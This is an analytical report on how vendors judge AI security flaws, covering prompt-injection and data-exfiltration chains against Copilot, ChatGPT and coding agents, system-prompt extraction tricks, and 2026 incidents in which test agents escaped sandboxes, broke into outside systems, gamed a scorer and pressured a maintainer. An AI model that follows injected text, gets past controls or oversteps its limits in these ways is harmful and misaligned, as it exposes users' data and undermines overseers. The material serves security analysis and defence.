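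The security firm Varonis found the other three attacks, Reprompt, SearchLeak and CoSnitch. In each, the victim clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft address, and the link carried the attacker's prompt into the victim's Copilot session. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026), Copilot's protection against leaks covered only the initial request, so Reprompt got past it by repeating the request. The attacker's server then sent further questions based on the earlier answers, even after the victim had closed the chat.

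The table compares the five attacks. The scores use CVSS, the standard formula for rating a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10. EchoLeak's score comes from BeyondMachines' *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot AI called EchoLeak enabled data exfiltration*, CoSnitch's from Notebookcheck and ReLeak's from Infosecurity Magazine. Reprompt's dates come from The Next Web, and ReLeak's from Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*.

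| Attack | Entry point | Victim and action needed | Data at risk | CVSS score | Time to a fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email | An employee asks Copilot a routine question | Anything in Copilot's context, such as company files | 9.3 | About 5 months, to June 2025 |
| Reprompt | Link | A consumer clicks once | Location, chat history, recently opened files | Unknown | About 5 months, to January 2026 |
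| SearchLeak | Link | An employee clicks once | Emails, login codes, meeting details, company files | 6.5 | Unknown; fixed in June 2026 |
| CoSnitch | Link | A consumer clicks once | Chats, and any connected email, files and calendar | 8.8 | About 8 months, to August 2026 |
| ReLeak | Email | An employee asks Copilot a routine question | Emails, documents, financial information | 8.6 for the sandbox route | 1 to 4 months, to November 2026 |

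The time taken to fix a vulnerability can include a failed attempt that the total doesn't show. Microsoft tried to fix EchoLeak in April 2025 but found further problems in May, according to Fortune (2025).

The scores don't simply follow the number of clicks. CoSnitch needed a click but scored higher than the ReLeak route that needed none. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft marked SearchLeak critical, although the company's AI classification rates a theft that needs a click as only Important. SearchLeak's score is also in doubt. The US National Vulnerability Database reportedly gave it 7.5, but The Next Web found 6.5 in both the database and Microsoft's own record. Severity therefore seems harder to predict than whether Microsoft will accept an attack. Microsoft accepted all five, and in each one an outsider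 could take somebody else's private data.

### A victim, a theft, or both

Microsoft (2025) distinguishes an indirect injection from its security impact, and Russell's findings show how the company applies that distinction. His reports included indirect injection, so the instructions could have come from someone other than the user. But the injection leaked Microsoft's system prompt, which Microsoft doesn't promise to protect. Microsoft evidently did not count control of another person's assistant as a security impact when the attacker took nothing of value from that person.

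Two reports about the sandbox allow a closer comparison. Russell ran commands inside it, and Microsoft rejected the report. Cato's researchers also ran code inside it, but the instructions arrived in an outsider's email and the code sent the victim's data to an external server. According to Punto Informatico, Microsoft had documented that the sandbox blocked outgoing traffic, so the attack crossed a stated boundary. Microsoft scored that flaw 8.6. Both reports involved running code in the sandbox, so that can't explain the different verdicts, though the comparison is limited because the two parties may have tested different Copilot products.

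Running commands in a sandbox can matter even if no file is stolen. In April 2025 the Dutch firm Eye Security found a way to run system-level commands in the sandbox of Microsoft's enterprise Copilot. Microsoft patched the flaw, according to Windows Report's *Security Flaw in Microsoft Copilot Enterprise Let Attackers Run Code, Now Patched* (2025). The boundary at issue was between a user's code and the system meant to contain it. A user who takes over that system may be able to harm other people later, which gives a vendor a reason to act early.

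The five attacks in the table can't show whether Microsoft requires a victim, a theft of data, or both, because they all involved both. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* describes CVE-2026-55145, which comes closer to separating the two requirements. The researcher Måløy showed that hidden instructions in outside emails could make Copilot in Outlook change the meeting times in a user's daily summary, report a cyberattack that wasn't happening, or add internal material to a reply addressed to the attacker.

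Only the last of these is a theft. The wrong meeting time is false output, like a hallucination, but an outsider caused it. Microsoft's classification lists influencing the output as one of the lesser impacts, which suggests that the company might have issued a CVE for the meeting times alone. If so, it counts false output as a security matter when an attacker plants it. But Microsoft put all three behaviours under one CVE, and the leak may have been the reason it issued one. The Word document that crashed Copilot raises the same question about availability, since an attacker could send it to somebody else without learning anything about them.

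In every accepted case, someone could take, change or gain control of something Microsoft had committed to protect, usually for another user. This explains why Russell's reports failed, and it doesn't imply that he misunderstood what Copilot did.

### Serious attacks built from small flaws

Applying the boundary rule means judging each report by what it achieves, which works less well when several minor flaws combine into a serious attack. EchoLeak's main chain contained three vulnerabilities. SearchLeak also combined three weaknesses. According to The Cyber Express' *Critical SearchLeak Flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposed Sensitive Enterprise Data*, each posed limited risk on its own.

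SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* describes the three parts of the attack. A link placed a prompt in Copilot and made it search the victim's data. A timing error then let the browser act on the answer too early. The browser would normally have blocked a request to an unapproved site, but the attacker could get Bing's servers to make the request instead.

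Varonis reported all three parts together and got a CVE. If three researchers had each reported one part, Microsoft might well have accepted the Bing flaw, because tricking a server into making requests is a recognised type of vulnerability. But it could have closed the other two reports for the reasons it gave Russell. A link that opens Copilot with a question already filled in looks like a convenience, and a display error seems harmless if only the data's owner sees it.

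Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, demonstrated a full attack chain against Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2024. A malicious email or document took control of the assistant, which searched the user's other messages, hid what it found in invisible characters inside a link, and invited the user to click. Rehberger had reported parts of the chain before he could show the whole, so his case shows that a vendor can receive the pieces of a serious attack before anyone has demonstrated the damage they do together.

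The elements of Russell's reports have since appeared in more serious attacks, though nobody seems to have traced those attacks to him. One ReLeak route used the sandbox. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes a malicious document that led to a sandbox escape and let an attacker hold a live conversation with the victim's Copilot. Lahav calls this the first documented attack of its kind, which is debatable because Reprompt had already used earlier answers to choose later questions. The route from a document to the sandbox is more relevant here than whether the attack was the first.

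The rule also affects when researchers report. A researcher who will get neither money nor credit for a partial finding has a reason to keep it private until it fits into a chain, so the vendor learns about every part later. But if the vendor paid for parts, researchers would have less reason to do the difficult work of showing that the parts fit together, and the vendor would receive many more reports about features that never become part of a chain.

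### What CoSnitch's researchers learned from Copilot

CoSnitch is the strongest challenge to the view that information about an assistant is harmless. According to Notebookcheck, the Varonis researchers kept asking Copilot why a command could not run on its own. The replies explained each refusal, and one named an undocumented setting for Copilot's web address and the safeguards Microsoft had placed around it. The researchers used that description to build a working address.

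The attack could reach whatever the victim had shared with Copilot. It could also collect addresses and passwords from Gmail, files from Google Drive and events from a calendar if the victim had connected those services. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* adds that a web page could plant instructions in Copilot's permanent memory when the victim asked Copilot to summarize the page.

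If Varonis had stopped after the conversation and reported only the name of the setting, its report would have looked a lot like Russell's report on the system prompt. It would have contained accurate information about the product, obtained in the researcher's own session. Microsoft would probably have closed it.

OWASP takes a more conditional view of such disclosures. According to TecnetOne, OWASP doesn't consider exposing a system prompt inherently a vulnerability, but sees a real risk if the prompt contains sensitive data, enforces security rules or helps someone get around a control. The name of the hidden setting meets the last condition, but nobody could be sure of this until Varonis had built the address and tried it. OWASP's test would therefore have been hard to apply on the day the information came out.

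Microsoft's position still has a good defence. Security engineers normally assume that attackers will learn how a system works, and design it to be safe anyway. The serious fault in CoSnitch was that a stranger's link could run prompts in a signed-in user's session. An attacker might have found the setting by guessing or by studying the website, so merely stopping Copilot from mentioning it would have left customers exposed. OWASP similarly argues that attackers can work out a model's rules from its responses without seeing the prompt.

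CoSnitch therefore shows that a leaked prompt or setting can be useful to an attacker, but not that the leak is itself a vulnerability. In practice, Microsoft also seems to treat this information as useful to attackers. In Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, Rehberger writes that the company has put increasing effort into preventing system prompt extraction. Asking for the prompt in German used to work but no longer does. Copilot also refused to list its tools, although Rehberger quickly got around this by asking for a document instead. A company can reasonably strengthen a defence without promising that it will hold, but customers shouldn't take "not a vulnerability" to mean that the information is worthless.

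### Rating the chain once someone has shown it

Defenders of the boundary rule can reply that it accounts for attack chains once someone demonstrates them. Microsoft scored CoSnitch 8.8 after Varonis demonstrated the whole attack. It would be hard to give the first step a sensible score any earlier, because almost any feature could contribute to some attack. If Microsoft rated each step by the worst chain anyone could imagine, most steps would be critical and the ratings would no longer help staff decide what to fix first.

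This argument is convincing about ratings, but less so as a reason to close a report and take no further action, because waiting for the full chain is safe only if an honest researcher completes it before a criminal does. Cato knew of no customers affected by EchoLeak or ReLeak, so the wait may have harmed no one in those cases. But the absence of known victims is limited evidence. Varonis warned that inspecting the initial prompt in Reprompt could not reveal what had been taken, because the real instructions came later from the attacker's server.

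Rating only the full chain can also leave attackers with steps they can reuse. Breaking one step stops a particular attack, but the remaining steps may work in the next one. SearchLeak used Bing to get data past the browser's restrictions, and Microsoft fixed it in June 2026. Between July 29 and August 20, Cato reported the ReLeak flaws, one of which also sent data out through Bing. This overlap suggests that vendors should examine each component of a chain after they have stopped the attack, although the two Bing flaws may have been quite different and Microsoft may have repaired the earlier one completely.

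All three Varonis attacks also began with a link that carried a prompt. This is weaker evidence of an incomplete fix than it looks, because Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, a month before Microsoft patched Reprompt, and SearchLeak affected a different product. The same firm also found all three, and researchers tend to look again where they have already succeeded.

### Counting the rejected reports that matter later

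The dispute would be easier to settle if anyone knew how often the behaviour in a rejected report later becomes part of an accepted attack. Microsoft could take a random sample of the AI reports it rejected in a given year and check whether any attack it accepted in the next two years used the same behaviour. If reviewers checked 299 rejected reports and found no such case, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 1%, because a 1% rate would produce at least one case in a sample that size about 95% of the time.

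Even a low rate wouldn't necessarily justify the rule. Suppose Microsoft rejected 1,000 reports and five of them later became parts of five different attacks. Only 0.5% of the rejected reports would have mattered, but if Microsoft accepted ten chained attacks over the same period, half of those attacks would have contained something the company already knew about. Following up rejected reports would take a lot of work for each one that mattered, but it might have prevented half of the serious attacks.

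Even the second figure would need careful interpretation, because fixing the rejected part might not have stopped the attack. The researchers could have found a substitute, so reviewers would have to check, for each chain, whether another route was available at the time. The count would also leave out researchers who never reported a part because they expected a rejection.

Outsiders can't do this study because they don't see the rejected reports. Russell's reports are unusual because he made them public. If few accepted attacks turned out to include behaviour from an earlier rejected report, Microsoft could justify continuing to close such reports. If many did, the company could keep its definition of a vulnerability but log rejected behaviour as a known weakness, check new attacks against the log, and credit the original finder when there was a match.

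## How tool access changes what counts as harm

Attackers can turn a minor flaw into a serious one. A vendor can too, by adding a feature such as the hiring assistant's email tool, even if the model itself gets no worse.

### What each capability adds

Five capabilities account for most of the added danger:

- Untrusted input makes the mistake possible, because someone other than the user can now put text in front of the model.
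- Private data gives an attacker something to steal, although nobody else can see it while it stays in the user's session.
- A way to send data out, such as loading a web link, turns the mistake into a breach of confidentiality.
- Memory keeps an instruction alive after the user has closed the document it came from.
- The power to act, for example by sending email or editing a record, extends the damage to integrity and availability.

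*HackedGPT*, published by the security firm Tenable in November 2025, describes seven vulnerabilities and attack techniques in ChatGPT. Tenable's researchers concluded that ChatGPT uses a second model, SearchGPT, to open web pages, and that SearchGPT can't see the user's memories or conversation. SearchGPT readily followed instructions planted in the comments under a blog post. An attacker could use this to add a malicious link to a summary, but couldn't steal the user's data, because SearchGPT had no access to it.

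The separation failed because SearchGPT's answer becomes part of the conversation that ChatGPT reads. The researchers got SearchGPT to end its answer with a further instruction. When the user sent another message, ChatGPT, which did have private data, followed that instruction. A display bug hid the instruction from the user. OpenAI's software checks links before showing them, but it trusted a domain that the researchers could use to send information out. They also got ChatGPT to save an instruction in its long-term memory, so later responses leaked data even in new conversations.

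OpenAI's design resembles David C's advice to give few privileges to a model that reads strangers' text. The attack suggests that designers must also treat that model's output as untrusted, because strangers can otherwise use it to influence a model with more access.

Like the parts of the Copilot attack chains, several of the seven findings would probably look minor if reported separately. Tenable worked with OpenAI to fix some of the flaws. The researchers did most of their tests on the older GPT-4o, but several of the attacks still worked on GPT-5.

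### One invoice in four products

Suppose a supplier shares a document with a company's accounts clerk. Hidden text in the document tells the clerk's AI assistant to forward a customer's invoice to an outside address. The clerk asks only for a summary, but the model wrongly treats the hidden text as an instruction. Four products use this model and differ only in their tools.

An assistant that can only summarise has neither the invoice nor a way to forward it. If it only mentions that the document contains an instruction to forward the invoice, it has summarised correctly. But it may instead claim to have sent the invoice, or tell the clerk to send it. Under the boundary test, neither response is a vulnerability, though Microsoft might list the influence on the summary as a lesser impact. On the broad view, both are flaws because the supplier's text redirected the model. On the harm-based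 view, the result matters if the clerk believes the summary and sends the invoice.

An assistant that can also read mail and load links can find the invoice and leak its contents through a link, even without a forwarding tool. If a researcher shows that the contents reached an outside server, most vendors would accept the report. If a link filter blocked the request, they would probably close the report. The harm-based view leads to the same decisions, since a blocked request hurts nobody, but under the broad view both cases are flaws.

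An assistant that can also send mail forwards the invoice, and all three views count that as a flaw. The supplier could also make the assistant send messages in the clerk's name, which damages integrity as well as confidentiality. But the agreement among the three views depends on what the clerk asked for. If the clerk had told the assistant to do whatever the document required, the vendor could reasonably reply that the assistant had obeyed its user. A vendor might also point out that the clerk approved the message, which raises the separate question of who is responsible.

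An assistant that can also run commands isn't limited to actions its designers had in mind. It could copy or delete the clerk's other files if the commands can reach them. The three views would still agree, but the expected damage would be much greater. They would disagree again if the commands ran in a sandbox with no private data and no outside connection. Microsoft rejected Russell's report about commands in Copilot's sandbox, although in that case the user had typed the instructions.

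| What the product can do | Boundary test | Broad researcher view | Harm-based view | Where they converge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only summarise | Not a vulnerability, perhaps a lesser impact | Flaw | Reportable if the summary leads to a loss | They don't |
| Also read mail and load links | Vulnerability if the invoice gets out | Flaw either way | Reportable if the invoice gets out | Once the invoice gets out |
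| Also send mail | Vulnerability | Flaw | Reportable | On the forwarded invoice |
| Also run commands | Vulnerability, probably more severe, unless a sandbox contains it | Flaw | Reportable if the commands do damage | On any damage outside the sandbox |

The expected loss from n malicious documents is

n × p × L,

where p is the chance that the model obeys the hidden text and L is the average loss when it does. Take p = 0.5%, the lowest rate in the Gray Swan competition, and 1,000 malicious documents. The model obeys five times in every product, which means five odd summaries in the simplest one and five stolen invoices in the one that sends mail. Retraining the model lowers p for all four products at once, which is a good reason to take the broad view seriously. Removing a tool or closing a route lowers L for one product, and usually does so more reliably. The calculation assumes that p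 stays the same when a vendor adds tools, which may not be true.

### Two agents built with Copilot Studio

Microsoft's Copilot Studio lets a company's employees build agents without writing code. The research firm Zenity used it to copy an agent built by the consultancy McKinsey. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection*, an email with injected instructions made the copy reply to the attacker with customer data from Salesforce, a sales database. As in the invoice example, the product could send email, but here it had access to more valuable records. Microsoft blocked the reported attack route in late April 2025, most likely with a filter, though Zenity warned that filters aren't enough.

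The other demonstration, in Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), is harder to classify. Tenable built a travel-booking agent and filled it with invented customers and card numbers. The firm gave the agent restrictive instructions and a tool meant to fetch one reservation at a time. When a tester asked for reservations 23 to 25, the agent used the tool repeatedly and returned the card details for all three. Another prompt got the agent to change the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0.

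The card details leaked with little model error, because the agent did what its user asked with a tool that could reach everyone's bookings. The Meta AI bug that exposed strangers' conversations had a similar outcome, but Meta ran the faulty server. In the travel agent, the check was missing from something a Microsoft customer might build, and Tenable advises those customers to limit which records an agent can read and which fields it can change. Microsoft could apply the boundary test and decline a report of such a leak because, although the separation between two travellers had plainly failed, Microsoft had never promised to enforce it.

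The free trip shows how tools can turn false output into a security problem. Without tools, the agent might have wrongly told a customer that the trip was free, which most vendors would call a content issue. Because the agent had permission to edit the booking, it entered the false price in the company's records. Google pays its highest AI reward for similar rogue actions, provided they change a victim's account or data.

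### OWASP's list for agents

OWASP published a separate list of risks for agents in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduces the ten categories with examples from real products. EchoLeak appears under goal hijack, in which text redirects an agent. Tool misuse, abuse of identity and privileges, unexpected code execution and memory poisoning each have their own category, so the list matches an agent's capabilities more closely than a single entry for prompt injection could. Four more categories cover compromised components, insecure messages between agents, failures that spread from one system to another, and people who trust an agent's explanation too readily.

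The OWASP categories overlap. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* illustrates tool misuse with an invoice-processing agent that someone tricks into emailing sensitive documents to an outsider. An analyst could just as well classify that attack as goal hijack. The overlap makes the list more useful as a checklist for designers than as a basis for counting attacks.

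Sotiropoulos and colleagues claim that once AI began taking actions, "the nature of security changed forever." This seems too strong for the first nine categories. Confidentiality, integrity and availability still describe the damage well, and tools mainly determine which of the three a model's mistake can affect. The claim is more persuasive for the tenth category, rogue agents, which covers misalignment (behaviour that departs from what an agent's makers or users intended), concealment and self-directed action, none of which requires an attacker.

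### Breaches with no outside attacker

In a version of the invoice example without the hidden instruction, the clerk asks the command-running assistant to get an invoice approved by five o'clock. The approval system rejects the invoice, so the assistant finds a manager's password in a file and uses it to approve the invoice. The assistant has broken into an account, although the clerk wanted only an ordinary approval and no outsider was involved.

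In 2026, agents did something similar to real organisations while their developers or outside evaluators were testing their hacking ability. The largest case involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents escaped an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate from the internet. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also took control of a computer cluster in OpenAI's research network. Most of the activity came from an internal research model, and OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

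Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the agents' conduct over six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. Greenblatt's 2026 summary of the report puts the number of agents at about 1,200. Within four hours, the agents found a way to cheat on any task in the test, and they then spent days trying to make the scorer accept the cheating. OpenAI later found that this effort was pointless because its scorer didn't include the check they were trying to satisfy.

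"Attack" is an awkward word for what the agents did, given their motives. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things," according to Fortune (2026). A definition that depended on malice would exclude this case, even though Hugging Face had to deal with an intrusion much like one carried out by human criminals.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three Anthropic models had broken into the systems of three organisations since April. One model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's production data. Another, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems. The third stopped when it identified its target as real.

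Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January. CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says* describes how an early version of Opus 4.6 made its own target unreachable and tried to quit eight times. The test software didn't let it, so the model broke into a third party's system and read someone's personal information.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar experience in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

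| Who ran the tests | How agents reached the internet | Most serious outcome | The organisation's own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | They broke out of a closed environment | Intrusion into Hugging Face's systems | "Unprecedented cyber incident", later a "warning shot" |
| Anthropic and its testing partner | A misconfiguration had left access open | Intrusions into outside organisations, with stolen credentials and data | An "operational failure", later misalignment |
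| AISI | AISI had deliberately allowed access | A failed attempt to plant malicious code | "Unsanctioned" behaviour |

The three views fit these events less well than they fit the stolen invoice. The boundary test fits poorly because most of the protections belonged to other companies and the intruder was the developer's own model. The harm-based view applies easily to the Hugging Face case but less easily to AISI's, in which people stopped the agent in time.

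The broad view covers part of what happened at OpenAI. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it recognised that this might do unauthorised harm, but it proceeded after another agent posted a message approving it. The message worked much like a prompt injection, although both agents were part of the same tests. OpenAI now plans to train its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, which is the defence that follows from the broad view.

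### What each label leads a company to fix

A single event can be a vulnerability, a misconfiguration, a model failure and an incident at once. Companies have to decide which to focus on, because each needs a different fix.

| Label | What the company repairs | What the repair leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | The software flaw that the agents exploited | Why the agents were looking for flaws |
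| Misconfiguration | Network settings, test instructions and checks before each run | How the model behaves when access is intentional |
| Model failure | Training, and tests of the model's behaviour | Whether the next test environment is secure |
| Incident | Detection, containment, notice to victims and rules for stopping a run | The cause |

The Hugging Face case involved vulnerabilities in the ordinary sense, because agents exploited previously unknown flaws in a third-party package service and in Hugging Face's own software. OpenAI reported the flaws in the package service to its maker, as a human researcher would (OpenAI, 2026). Patches help everyone who uses that software, but a capable agent may find other flaws in other products. The term "vulnerability" explains less about the three cases Anthropic disclosed in July, in which the models used basic techniques, such as exploiting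 weak passwords.

Anthropic at first explained its cases as mainly the result of misconfiguration. On July 30 it called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a model during a test). It had told the models that they had no internet access, so they could arguably have mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic still believes that none of its four cases would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

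However, misconfigured internet access can't explain all the events. OpenAI's agents had to break out of a closed environment, and AISI's had permission to use the internet. But all three sets of tests involved hacking exercises with some of the usual safeguards switched off, and many of the tasks were very hard or impossible. OpenAI's test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Impossible tasks therefore seem to increase the danger, and the same models may not behave this way when summarising a document.

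Anthropic revised its diagnosis twice. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, 2026, described "a failure of operational security, as well as two alignment issues." In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on September 9, 2026, Anthropic admitted that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now described two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task that could do harm.

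The new diagnosis rests partly on replays, in which Anthropic's researchers restarted the models from points partway through the runs and changed the evidence in front of them. Mythos 5 barely changed its actions when it saw stronger signs that the systems were real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal model that stopped in the original run continued in most of the replays, so its restraint may have been luck. That result gives less reason for the optimism in Anthropic's July account, which noted that the newest of the three models was the one that stopped.

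The replays also suggest that clearer instructions would help some models more than others. Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time in a simulated version of its case, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic found that the two newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the 30% figure doesn't measure how often they would attack a real company.

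AISI's results also suggest that how often agents take these actions depends on the model. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The five other models took none in 44 runs. The true difference between the models may be smaller, because the runs weren't fully independent. Later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

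Some outsiders interpret the behaviour differently. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the model in the January case was "fundamentally confused about what is happening." If confusion is the main problem, better information about the environment might be enough to prevent the behaviour. Confusion explains Opus 4.6 quite well. When Anthropic questioned it afterwards, it always described the target as part of the exercise, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*. Confusion is a poorer explanation of Mythos 5, which continued despite stronger evidence that the target was not part of the exercise. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, prefers the term "genie behavior", which suggests a wish granted in a way the person never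 wanted.

A company can also change how a model behaves without retraining it. OpenAI found that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during the hacking test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's normal software and system prompt. This is a reason to be careful with the phrase "model failure", since customers use a model together with everything the vendor has built around it.

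Calling the breach an "incident" focuses attention on the response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several signs that agents were breaking out of their test environments. A team had noticed the message board and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled an outage in July didn't understand their significance. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) treats this failure to respond as the main problem. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight during the investigation.

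Anthropic had a similar problem. US Representative Casar's office pointed out in a letter that the earliest case then known had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's announcement. Closing the network connection would not have explained why nobody had noticed the intrusions.

Nobody seems to have been harmed in AISI's case, so it may not strictly be an incident. A narrower term would be "hazard", an event that could plausibly have led to harm. AISI called it a security incident because its staff had to contain it, and security teams commonly use the word that way.

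### Who checks the diagnosis

OpenAI and Anthropic each investigated themselves first, and outsiders have so far checked only part of their accounts. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). But OpenAI traced some of the behaviour to training in May and June, so its explanation of the cause rests largely on its own evidence. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to ask whether particular training runs caused misbehaviour and whether the planned repairs would address it. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

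Anthropic has agreed to give METR at least eight weeks to investigate its four cases, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period in which the cases occurred. By contrast, the earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), completed for METR in October, was based on a single internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto that review but removed nothing.

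An early explanation of an incident can also spread before anyone checks it. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, attributes the intrusions to misconfigured test environments. This is close to Anthropic's July explanation but omits most of the company's September diagnosis.

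### New rules for testing

The organisations have since changed their rules to address more than one diagnosis of the incident. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* sets out plans for infrastructure security, monitoring, alignment and incident response. OpenAI now requires software to monitor the written reasoning of models at or above GPT-5.6 Sol's level whenever they use tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards success at tasks. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

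Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify that the environment is closed, confirm that the task has a solution and monitor each run as it happens. Testers should also tell the model not to use the internet, rather than that it has no access, because the instruction still applies if someone has left the connection open. Anthropic has added a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution to its own pre-release tests.

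AISI will require staff to justify internet access for each evaluation. It is also introducing monitoring that can block actions during a run, because its earlier system raised the alarm only after the agents had acted.

Monitoring also has limits. When Anthropic ran some of its new monitors on the old transcripts, those that relied on the model's written reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour.

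These rules govern tests by the developers and their partners. They don't specify where an outside researcher should report an agent that breaks into someone's account during an ordinary task. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty might accept such a report under its general provision for user harm. But the account's owner might never have used the product, and the provision requires a discrete remedy, which doesn't exist for an agent's tendency to keep trying an impossible task.

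## Who is responsible when a product works as designed

Vendors sometimes accept a researcher's findings but deny that they describe a vulnerability. Anthropic and Microsoft responded this way to Forever Security's report about files that could read the disk, because the developer had clicked "Trust". Most disputes of this kind concern coding agents, which run programs on a developer's machine, and connectors, which link assistants to other software. The two sides disagree about who should have prevented the damage: the vendor, the developers who build on its software, the customer who set the product up, or the user who approved the action.

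### The vendors' case

A coding agent has to run commands to test the code it writes, so people who install one have chosen a program that runs other programs. Building a stranger's project often means running its scripts, with or without AI, and few people expect the maker of a text editor to check those scripts first.

The vendor also can't tell which projects a customer has good reason to trust. Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent. Its *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* describes a "shared responsibility model" in which customers decide which repositories (project folders with their history) and connectors to bring in, and the company gives them controls for managing that choice. Once a customer has approved a folder, the programs in it run with the customer's own permissions. On this view, the operating system limits what those programs can do, and a vendor that added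 a stricter limit might have to remove the function its customers wanted.

### The precedent in Windows

Microsoft made a similar argument about Windows long before it sold coding agents. Under its *Security Servicing Criteria for Windows*, first published in 2018, Microsoft intends to issue an update or guidance when a reported flaw is severe enough and violates the goal or intent of a security boundary or security feature. Otherwise it normally considers the flaw only for a later version of Windows.

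The kernel is the core of the operating system, and Microsoft promises that an ordinary user's program can't tamper with it. But since January 2019, the criteria have stated that no security boundary separates administrators from the kernel. Administrators can already disable security features and uninstall updates, so keeping them out of the kernel would protect very little.

This precedent supports a vendor best when the attacker gains little. An administrator who reaches the kernel already had nearly full control of the machine, but someone who creates a malicious repository starts with no access and ends up with everything the developer can reach. Windows won't necessarily stop this, because the program is running with its user's permission.

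Microsoft's treatment of consent prompts gives less support to the vendors' position. User Account Control prompts an administrator to approve system-wide changes. Microsoft classes it as defence in depth, an extra layer with known limits, and by default doesn't issue updates to fix bypasses. If Microsoft won't guarantee that prompt, it is hard to see why clicking a similar one should transfer responsibility to the user. Workspace Trust is a different product, though, and may be harder to bypass.

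The criteria can also change. In May 2026 Microsoft added a protection for cryptographic keys to its list of security features, and it intends this protection to hold even against an attacker with administrator rights. It still doesn't treat the step from administrator to kernel as a boundary, though.

### The researchers' case

Researchers reply that a click isn't informed consent if the user can't see what it permits. A developer may open a folder only to read the code and decide whether it is safe. If opening the folder runs the code, it runs before the developer can make that decision.

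They also argue that unsafe defaults spread. Suppose 10,000 developers build on a component that runs any command it receives, and 95% of them add a working safeguard. That still leaves 500 products exposed. The component's maker could have protected all 10,000 with one change, provided the developers installed the update. Even if the developers are partly to blame, the argument requires only that the vendor can prevent the harm more easily and reliably than they can.

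### Three agents on GitHub

GitHub is a site where developers store and share code. Its Actions service starts automated jobs when, for example, an outsider proposes a change or reports a problem. Project maintainers can give those jobs access keys and other credentials. Guan (2026), in *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*, describes the attacks for which Anthropic, Google and GitHub paid him. In each, an outsider's text made an AI agent publish a project's credentials on GitHub itself.

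Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic tool that checks proposed changes for flaws, followed instructions in the title of a proposed change and posted the keys as a security finding. Google's Gemini CLI Action posted its key in a public discussion. Jobs like these can start automatically, without approval from anyone at the victim project.

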